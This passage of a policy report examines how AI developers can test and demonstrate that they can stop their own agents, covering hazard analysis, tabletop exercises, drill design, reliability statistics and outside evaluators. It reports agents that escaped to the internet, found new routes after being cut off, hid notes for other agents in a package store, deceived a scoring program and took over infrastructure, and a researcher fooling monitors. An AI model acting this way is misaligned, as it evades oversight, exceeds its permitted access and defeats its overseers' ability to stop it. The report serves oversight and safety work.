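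Hazard analysis goes further by asking how a plan could cause harm even when every part works as designed. One method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is common in aviation, rail and defence. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies it to an AI company whose own research agent might try to send secret code outside. The analysis has four stages:

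1. List the losses the company wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with the instructions they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each instruction, ask how it could become unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe instruction.

In the third stage, analysts consider four possible errors. With a shutdown order, the team could fail to give it during a theft, give it when there is no theft, give it too late, or keep the system off too long after solving the problem. Mylius links a late shutdown to 12 of the 18 hazards in his example.

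Mylius also lists the possibility that an agent could use local file storage to preserve information through a memory reset. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents left notes in a package store that remained after their runs ended. OpenAI found that such notes often began as external memory, before other agents discovered them and started to collaborate. Mylius had considered only a single agent, but a company that included its package store in the same kind of diagram might well have asked what agents could leave there.

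Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to service reliability. They found defects whose early repair "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a small effort, but the estimate was made in hindsight and concerns ordinary outages. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely a failure is, and it can't analyse anything missing from the diagram, such as a forgotten model checkpoint.

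### Tabletop exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour games that RAND ran over two months in 2025. In each game, 11 to 14 players acted as senior national security officials advising the US president. In the first half, they learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was behind it. The second half was set a week later, by which time investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled and that were spreading around the world.

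In all four games, players wanted to shut down the infected machines but doubted the government could do so, whether selectively or all at once. They didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they relied on the official list of critical sectors. They also struggled to choose a response before they knew who was responsible. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war, whereas a rogue AI would have required rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Some measures made sense in either case, including isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised.

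These are useful findings about missing information and authority, and officials could act on them before a crisis. But they don't measure the government's ability to shut anything down. Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, with analysts from RAND and other organisations filling the other 33. The games also can't show how long a decision would take, because the story jumped forward a week between the two halves.

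RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran three similar games with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. According to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members at each session. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting a fictional model with government backing for cyberattacks, so the players at least knew which developer to contact.

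The US cyber agency held its first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that it lasted four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia and that participants included OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. The agency did not disclose the scenario. Practice at sharing information doesn't guarantee quick communication in a real incident. Two years after the exercise, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations almost by accident.

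AI developers hold crisis exercises of their own. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report from October, describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies preparing for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. The scenarios include a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or power and water. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, which tests a company's lobbying more than its ability to stop an agent.

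OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through" a range of scenarios, which sounds like a tabletop exercise. Anthropic declined to comment. Either company may run live drills that it doesn't publicise.

### Component tests and live drills

A component test can be quick and inexpensive. Engineers start a dummy job, order it to stop and time how long it takes to do so, and a program can repeat this hundreds of times a day. In August, OpenAI said it was adding automated probers that regularly check whether its controls work. A component test might have revealed the fault in the automatic stop that failed in September, but not the staff's confusion afterwards.

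The American agencies recommend that companies test their own monitors and controls by attacking them, using both people and AI systems. They consider AI attackers suitable only where an AI that exceeded its instructions couldn't harm critical systems. The Vanguard USA also reports that companies should check their shutdown mechanisms, monitors and logs before restarting agents after an incident. OpenAI's quick restart in July shows why this matters, although its agents escaped by a route that a test of the known controls could have missed.

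Live drills use a real system. The stand-down drill that Homeland Security News Wire published in November 2026 requires agents to work as a team, because the July agents did things together that testing agents individually could have missed. An organisation would run the drill before giving its agents access to any system.

Under the proposal, the organisation should be sure that its agents "will obey an order to stop". It should also repeat the drill, this time cutting off the agents' access without relying on their cooperation.

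The drill is harder when the agent has unfinished work. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky suggests giving an agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update, then withdrawing its permission halfway through. Testers then check independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. They have to revoke each credential before it is due to expire, or they can't tell whether the revocation worked or the credential expired on its own.

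Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence systems, adds that operators should show they can continue essential work without the AI. Practising this would also make a real stop easier to order, because the team would have less to fear from losing its agents.

Staff who know the date of a drill can put their best people on duty, so only an unannounced drill tests detection and a normal shift's response. Real incidents provide similar evidence. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a hacking test, and within an hour it ended the runs and isolated the machines. Eurasia Review reports that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute's response time compares well with the five and a half hours OpenAI had needed just to begin its stop nine days earlier, although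 the institute's hour doesn't include the time before detection.

Unannounced drills may slow the response to a real incident if staff begin to suspect that every alert is a drill. Organisers can reduce this risk by holding drills at irregular intervals and requiring a full response to every alert until the drill is over.

Fault injection deliberately adds a degraded condition, such as an overloaded team or a login server that is down. It is the most direct way to find a hidden dependency. With a controlled test, Facebook might have discovered before its 2021 outage that its emergency network could fail along with the main one. But organisers can inject only the faults they think of, and combinations soon become too numerous to test, since even eight conditions form 28 pairs.

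### A model drill

The following drill combines a hidden start with two injected faults. A company could adapt the numbers to its own systems.

- **Agents:** A lead agent delegates work to 19 helpers. They write invented repair tickets on a copy of the company's ticket system, and the organisers own every outside address they can reach.
- **Work in progress:** The organisers keep a sealed list of 50 items that a complete stop must reach: the 20 running agents, 15 queued tasks, 10 credentials and 5 scheduled jobs.
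- **Hidden start:** A program picks a random minute in a four-week period that includes nights and weekends. The lead agent then contacts an address outside its approved list.
- **Absent responder:** The first person on call has secretly agreed not to answer.
- **Failed control path:** The normal stop command reports success but doesn't reach five of the agents.
- **Way out:** The organisers can end the drill with a separate switch that they have already tested, and they call it off if a real incident begins.
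- **Pass mark:** Staff must confirm the stop within 60 minutes, and nothing may still be active afterwards.

The organisers write down the pass mark beforehand, so nobody can adjust it to fit the result. During the four weeks, they also stage a few decoys, in which an agent does something unusual but permitted. Without decoys, a team that stopped everything at the slightest alert would get a perfect score.

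An invented result shows how to read the times.

| Time | Event | Step completed | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The lead agent contacts the forbidden address | | |
| 02:16 | A monitor raises an alert | Detection | 6 min |
| 02:17 | The system pages the first responder, who doesn't answer | | |
| 02:27 | The system pages a second responder | | |
| 02:44 | The second responder concludes that the alert is real | Recognition | 28 min |
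| 02:52 | She orders a stop of the whole group | Decision | 8 min |
| 02:53 | The command reports success, but only 15 agents have stopped | | |
| 03:09 | She has cut off and ended the other five | Action | 17 min |
| 03:40 | Staff finish their search and declare the stop complete | Confirmation, as far as staff know | 31 min |
| 06:00 | A scheduled job that staff overlooked runs | | |

By 03:40, 90 minutes after the start, the team had missed the time limit. The absent responder added 10 minutes and the failed command added 16, so the team would have needed 64 minutes even without these injected faults. The company should fix both problems, but it also has to speed up its investigation or its search to meet the limit.

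The responder ordered the stop 35 minutes after the first page and 25 minutes after the page to her, so she would have met a 30-minute rule like OpenAI's only if the time were counted from the second of these. A company with such a rule should decide in advance which page counts, because the first will sometimes go unanswered.

The organisers search queues, schedules, credentials and network traffic for leftovers, using records that don't come from the stop command. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies' October practices also warn about code that restarts an agent later, copied model weights and unmonitored inference. The organisers therefore look for items that agents created during the drill as well as those on the sealed list.

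In this example, staff found 48 of the 50 items, so the stop was 96% complete. They missed the job scheduled for 06:00 and a credential that the lead agent had passed to a helper. If the observers had gone home at 03:40, they would have recorded a slow but complete stop. Observers should keep watching until the last scheduled job would have run, and try each credential to check that it no longer works.

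This drill still uses cooperative agents. In a harder version, the organisers could instruct one agent to keep working by any route it can find, in a sandbox strong enough to contain it. This would show how well the stop works against an agent that resists, but only one as capable as the agent they used.

### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. The agents obtained the first secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. If the breach began then, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, over nine days earlier than the alert OpenAI actually received. The agents had been on the internet since 8 July, so even if the claim is correct, the monitors could have taken up to two days to detect them.

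This is reasonable evidence that the monitors can detect behaviour like that in July, but weak evidence that they would detect something new. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it improved its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it flags) for the types of behaviour in the incident "using the hindsight of our investigation". OpenAI doesn't say exactly which of those improvements were in the system behind the paging claim. But if it used the July incident both to improve the monitor and to test it, a good score was likely.

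Suppose a monitor catches 95% of incidents like July's and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds are equally common in future, it will catch 67.5% overall. Replaying the July incident would measure only the 95% rate, and only imprecisely, because the thousands of transcripts come from a single incident in which the agents shared ideas.

The July agents' reasoning was also fairly easy to read. OpenAI found them "highly explicit" in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the scoring program. A future model might reveal less, which would leave the same monitor with less evidence of deception.

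Replaying only the incident also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise. A monitor that flagged every transcript would also have caught the July agents, but the security team would soon have ignored it. OpenAI could publish how many times the same settings would have paged staff during several ordinary weeks.

OpenAI also ran its auto-review system on records of the incident. This system checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen and can block them or ask a person for approval. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This could have prevented more harm than a page, but old records can't show how the agents would have reacted to a refusal. When OpenAI closed their route to the internet on 6 July, they found another within two days.

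OpenAI could strengthen the replay test by freezing the monitor and then running it on incidents that played no part in its design. At least some of those incidents should come from sources other than the monitor, such as victims' reports, because cases the monitor found can't show what it misses. New incidents are also a good test. The quick alert in September is better evidence that OpenAI can detect incidents than the July replay, although OpenAI's monitoring under-rated some similar cases.

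Even a perfectly timed alert does not ensure that staff stop the agents promptly. After the accurate alert of 27 June, staff advised against ending the run, and the alerts of 19 July and September came hours before anyone stopped the agents.

A day's warning in July would have given OpenAI time to start ending the runs before the breach, even if it had responded no faster than it did. But the warning would have helped only if the responders had recognised the danger and prevented new runs from starting. To support the claim that the new system would have prevented the breach, OpenAI would have to give the old alert to staff who don't know the case and see what they do.

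### What 20 successful drills prove

If a measure fails on a fraction *p* of demands and one drill doesn't affect the next, the chance that *n* drills in a row all succeed is:

P(no failures) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate still compatible with 20 successes at 95% confidence, the calculation sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A measure that fails on about 14% of demands would pass 20 drills in a row one time in 20. A measure that passes all 20 may have a much lower failure rate, but 20 drills aren't enough to distinguish a measure that fails once in 100 demands from one that fails once in 10.

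The same formula gives the number of successes that would support a reliability of 99%, or a failure rate of at most 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The company therefore needs 299 drills without a failure. If one drill fails, the total rises to 473.

| Reliability to support, at 95% confidence | Drills needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
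| 99.9% | 2,995 |

At one drill a week, 299 drills take almost six years. The company will have replaced much of its software and staff by then, which conflicts with the calculation's assumption that the failure rate stays the same. The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent, that the organisers count every failure, and that the drills are a fair sample of real demands.

AI developers will find it hardest to make their drills a fair sample of real demands. If 5% of real demands involve a type of inference engine that the shutdown measure can't reach and no drill includes, it will fail at least that often, even after 3,000 successful drills. Varying the drills is therefore more useful than repeating the same one.

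Automated tests of a component can reach 299 runs in an afternoon, but they support claims only about that component. A company could reasonably state that its stop command is 99% reliable in the conditions it tested, and that its whole response chain has passed 20 drills. Real incidents that require the chain also count towards its total. The October practices encourage companies to share near-misses with the government, and these reports could add to the evidence if they include successful stops.

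A company learns more quickly from a failed drill than from a successful one. A measure that is 99% reliable fails its first drill only one time in 100, so such a failure is a good reason to doubt the rating. It also gives engineers something specific to repair.

### Faults that a test can't find

A shutdown measure can break unnoticed long before anyone needs it, for example when somebody adds a cluster that ignores the stop command. Engineers who maintain industrial safety systems account for such faults by calculating a measure's average unavailability, the share of time during which a hidden fault would make it fail if used.

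If the test finds every fault, a fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half the test interval on average. With 0.1 hidden faults a year and a test every quarter:

average unavailability ≈ faults per year × test interval ÷ 2 = 0.1 × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 1.25%

Now suppose that the test can find only 70% of faults. The other 30% stay hidden until the company replaces the system, which in this example happens after three years:

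| Kind of fault | Calculation | Unavailability |
|---|---|---|
| The test can find it | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.25 ÷ 2 | 0.9% |
| The test can't find it | 0.3 × 0.1 × 3 ÷ 2 | 4.5% |
| Total | | 5.4% |

The measure is unavailable more than four times as often as it would be with a complete test, and most of that unavailability comes from faults that the quarterly test will never find. Testing monthly instead would lower unavailability only to 4.8%. Keeping the quarterly test and adding a thorough annual test that finds the remaining faults would lower it to 2.4%. For a shutdown measure, the quarterly test might stop one idle model, while the annual test would cover every type of engine, use the backup controls and include a live drill.

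The formula assumes that faults appear at a constant rate, that engineers repair them at once and that testing doesn't cause new ones. It is also an approximation that works only when faults are rare. One fault in ten years may be optimistic for an AI developer that changes its infrastructure every week. With one hidden fault a year and the same quarterly test, a fuller calculation gives an unavailability of roughly 40%.

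## Who should check, and whether a demonstrated stop should be required

A developer that tests its own shutdown measure chooses the test conditions and which results to publish. Outsiders could provide a more independent check. Several outsiders worked inside AI companies in 2026, mostly to study how agents behave and whether monitors catch them.

### Outside checks so far

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a risk assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that METR published in May. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about their use. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But it judged that the agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company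 made shutting it down a high priority.

METR gave an outside opinion on whether developers can stop their own agents, but did not order a stop and time it. The opinion also assumes that the company is already investigating and that it considers the shutdown urgent. Neither was true for most of the 11 days in July when OpenAI's agents were on the internet unnoticed. Even if METR is right about the shutdown itself, agents could do serious damage before anyone begins one.

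In one part of the exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, so disabling or fooling them would be much harder for a model if Anthropic monitored its reasoning.

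The outside investigation of the July intrusion was narrower. OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They spent six days at the company over three visits. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they did not understand how the agents organised themselves until the last day. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, said the investigation had arguably missed the most important part, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure. That part includes the 5 hours and 34 minutes between the alert and the first stops.

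METR had asked for more than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and that they be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

Evaluators who stay longer could see more, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto what the researchers publish, but it can remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this much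 freedom. Organisations on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Among other claims, it will assess whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged.

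Money and control over publication make it harder to judge how independent these evaluators are. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, which Anthropic pays for the work and with which it already ran a joint business group. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. The choice of Accenture is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own conditions for evaluating frontier models, which include economic independence.

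On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Either way, staff who fear dismissal may tell evaluators less.

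None of these reviewers has published a timed test of a developer's shutdown. The embedded evaluators could run one, since they would have access to internal systems and staff. OpenAI has said its assessors will prioritize alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, but it is unclear whether that includes timing a shutdown.

### The dispute over the logs

Raw logs would let outsiders time the July response without staging a test. In a letter on 10 August, 29 members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI to publish the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They also asked when OpenAI had fully stopped the agents, when it could have stopped them, and what that would have required.

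OpenAI replied without providing the logs. Casar (2026) dates the reply to 31 August, two days earlier than press reports did. He says the company instead offered a conference presentation, a blog post, the METR and Redwood investigation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog, which makes the package store's software. He records no reason for withholding the logs. When senators made similar inquiries in September, OpenAI told AP that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). That report is useful, but it omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

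There are legitimate reasons to withhold some of the material, since attack logs can contain working passwords and details of unrepaired flaws. But eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* notes that researchers could study the agents' behaviour without either. The times when responders read an alert, ordered a stop and confirmed it would be even less sensitive, and OpenAI could publish those separately.

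Anthropic also withheld its logs of the break-ins that happened during tests. It assured Congress that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-ins, and Casar replied that no outsider could evaluate this without the logs. The assurance has the same weakness as OpenAI's claim that its new monitors would have caught the July agents.

Senators also objected to the limits on the outside investigation. Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of restricting independent auditing. He cited other researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website. Senator Josh Hawley complained that the investigators could not query the main model in the attack and that OpenAI had redacted important details (MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026)).

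The investigators' account only partly supports these complaints. They confirmed that they could not query the model, but OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They also wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The limits on dates and topics mattered more, because they excluded all of OpenAI's response from 19 July onwards.

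Governments can also obtain records without the company's consent. Gizmodo (2026) reports that Alabama subpoenaed all documents related to the attack, with a deadline of 14 September. But the public may not see what a state obtains.

### The argument for a mandate

The argument for making developers demonstrate their stops has four premises:

1. Nobody can rely on a stop that its owner has not tested under stress.
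2. Developers can run realistic tests safely.
3. Outsiders can judge the results.
4. The benefit of these tests exceeds their cost.

Therefore, developers should have to demonstrate that they can stop their systems.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that developers won't do enough voluntarily. The evidence so far supports this assumption, since companies have invited outsiders in but still largely decide what those outsiders examine. That evidence could change if an embedded evaluator published a demanding, timed test.

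California's advisers support requiring a demonstrated stop. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to have a way to stop their systems but not to test it. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory testing standards and independent assessments, but shutdown tests aren't among the requests listed in Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

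Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that a required switch would let organisations rely on controls they can verify instead of vendors' claims. This is true only if someone verifies the controls. His company sells security software, as do the other security firms ITPro quotes, and could benefit if customers worry more about control over AI.

### Do drills predict real incidents?

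One objection to requiring a demonstrated stop is that testing doesn't help much, even if an untested stop is unreliable. The incidents of 2026 differed widely, from Anthropic's nationality order in June to OpenAI's unnoticed agents in July and its failed automatic stop in September. A company could rehearse for one of these until it passed every time and still be unprepared for the next incident.

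A drill can be useful without predicting how an incident will begin, because very different incidents still depend on the same duty roster, stop command and list of running models. If a drill reveals a missing engine or an unanswered page, that finding matters whatever the next agent does. A successful drill is a much less reliable guide to whether the measures would work in a new kind of incident, so requiring drills is better for exposing bad measures than for certifying good ones.

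Passing might also create false confidence. Managers with a certificate might approve riskier experiments or neglect their monitors. OpenAI showed similar overconfidence in July, without any certificate, when it resumed testing right after repairing its package store. Regulators could state on each certificate what the developer stopped and under which conditions, and make the certificate expire after major infrastructure changes. This could reduce the risk, but some readers will still notice only that the developer passed.

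Untested stops seem common among organisations that use AI agents. ITPro reports that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The survey doesn't cover frontier developers specifically. An untested stop may still work, but the survey suggests that many organisations wouldn't know whether theirs does.

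### Can developers test safely?

Live drills can interrupt services that other people depend on. Guccione thinks smaller companies are most exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. If a developer serves 10 million requests an hour, testing a worldwide withdrawal for six minutes would affect a million of them. Limiting the test to 1% of traffic would reduce that to 10,000, and the developer could choose customers who had agreed to take part and had a backup.

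A small test may miss faults that appear only under a full load, but it could still show whether the stop reaches each type of engine. The developer could simulate the full load on a separate system.

The test can also go wrong. The July intrusion began in a test, and so did the break-ins at Irregular and Anthropic. If a regulator made companies release capable, hostile agents to prove they could stop them, it might cause the kind of incident it wanted to prevent.

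Most parts of a shutdown can be tested without such an agent. A harmless program can queue tasks and pass on credentials, and staff still have to find and stop everything. A person can also play the attacker, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. This is safer because the person can stop when asked, but one researcher can't match the speed or number of the July agents. The second premise therefore holds for most drills but only partly for tests against agents that resist. Developers should run those tests in stronger isolation, give the agents less access, and accept that the results will be less realistic.

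### Can outsiders judge the results?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would miss whatever they had no time to read. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

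Krell's objection is strong against a general audit of a company's safety but weaker against a shutdown test. To check a test, reviewers need its start time, an independent record of what was running, and a way to confirm that it has stopped. Six people could do this many times a year. The hard part is knowing whether the list of running models is complete, and OpenAI's own staff failed at this in July. Anthropic's exception for model architecture shouldn't prevent METR from checking such a list, because the list shows where models run rather than how they work internally.

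Publishing results could help attackers. Someone who knows that a company takes 40 minutes to stop an agent at night can plan a 30-minute attack, and someone who knows which cluster the stop command misses can use that cluster. Developers also worry about trade secrets. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Barring them could make it harder to compare developers.

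But an outsider can judge a result without publishing every detail. Security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they make it public, and a reviewer could do the same with a failed drill. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, told The New York Times that reviewers get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also protect their intellectual property. Her comparison supports giving outsiders access, though not necessarily publishing everything they find.

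### Is the benefit worth the cost?

A simple condition for the fourth premise is:

yearly reduction in the chance of a failed stop × harm avoided per failed stop > yearly cost of the drills

Hugging Face has demanded $100 million from OpenAI after the July attack, which gives a rough scale for the cost of a failed stop, although the demand is not a measure of the damage. If a failed stop costs $100 million and a drill programme costs $5 million a year, the programme must lower the yearly chance of such a failure by more than five percentage points to more than cover its cost. A company that faces one serious incident a year and cuts its failure rate from 23% to 10% would avoid $13 million a year in expected losses. A company that faces one every ten years would avoid only $1.3 million a year, less than the drills cost. Much larger harms would change the result, but their probability is much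 harder to estimate.

The developer pays for the drills, but other companies and the public may bear much of the harm. This gives developers a reason to test less than is worthwhile for society as a whole.

An intruder who gains control of a central switch could shut down every service at once. Someone who disabled Control Room, for instance, could halt OpenAI's research, because the engines would then reject every request. That risk may be acceptable in a research cluster, but the same design in a hospital's software could endanger patients. Developers can reduce the risk by separating the controls for different services and requiring two people to approve the broadest stops, though these measures make shutdowns somewhat slower.

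Officials could also misuse the switch or make a mistake. Anthropic considered the June order a misunderstanding, but the affected customers still lost access. Requiring a demonstration gives officials no new power to order a stop, but it makes their existing powers easier to use, because a company can no longer say that a narrow or rapid shutdown is technically impossible. Courts and clear legal tests have to limit those powers, because relying on a slow or clumsy switch to limit them would also delay justified orders.

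The UK government raised a different objection when it rejected an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government's position is that Britain can't simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home wouldn't prevent people elsewhere from building or misusing them. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point similarly told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

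These objections count against a national switch for all AI, but not against testing whether a developer can stop the copies it runs itself, such as the agents OpenAI struggled to stop in July and September.

In the TechRadar article, an executive at the analytics company ThoughtSpot argues that instead of broad shutdowns, companies need containment, meaning the ability to revoke an agent's credentials and its access to one system while everything else keeps running. ThoughtSpot sells software to businesses, so it has an interest in avoiding broad shutdowns. The advice is still sensible, but it isn't really an alternative to a demonstrated stop, because revoking credentials is one way to stop an agent, and a company can test how quickly and completely it works.

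### Options between secrecy and full publication

Regulators could require less than a public test of every system.

| Option | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential results to a regulator | Weaknesses, methods and trade secrets | The public has to trust the regulator |
| Published times without methods | The details most useful to attackers | A developer can choose easy drills |
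| Drills on internal systems only | Customers' services | They don't test a withdrawal from customers |

A regulator that receives full results in confidence can compare companies and order repairs without revealing weaknesses to attackers. But secrecy also makes the regulator harder to check. The Next Web points out that outsiders don't know whether the European Commission has used its power to restrict or withdraw a model, because its AI Office publishes nothing. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that both supporters and opponents of regulation criticized the White House's confidential framework for testing models before release. A regulator could at least publish who took part, how many drills failed and whether the companies repaired the faults.

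Customers would learn more from published times if the regulator sets when timing starts and requires companies to count failures. Otherwise a developer could publish the time for a single step, as OpenAI did with Control Room. Publishing the slowest result, the number of drills and the share held at night would reveal little about how to defeat the stop. A company could delay publishing a particularly bad result until it had fixed the cause.

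Internal drills would be the easiest to introduce. They would cover the research clusters where OpenAI's two slow stops took place, and no customer would lose service. But they would not have revealed the difficulty Anthropic had in June with separating its users. A developer could check for that problem by creating test accounts to represent different groups of customers, cutting off one group's access, and confirming that the others can still use the model.
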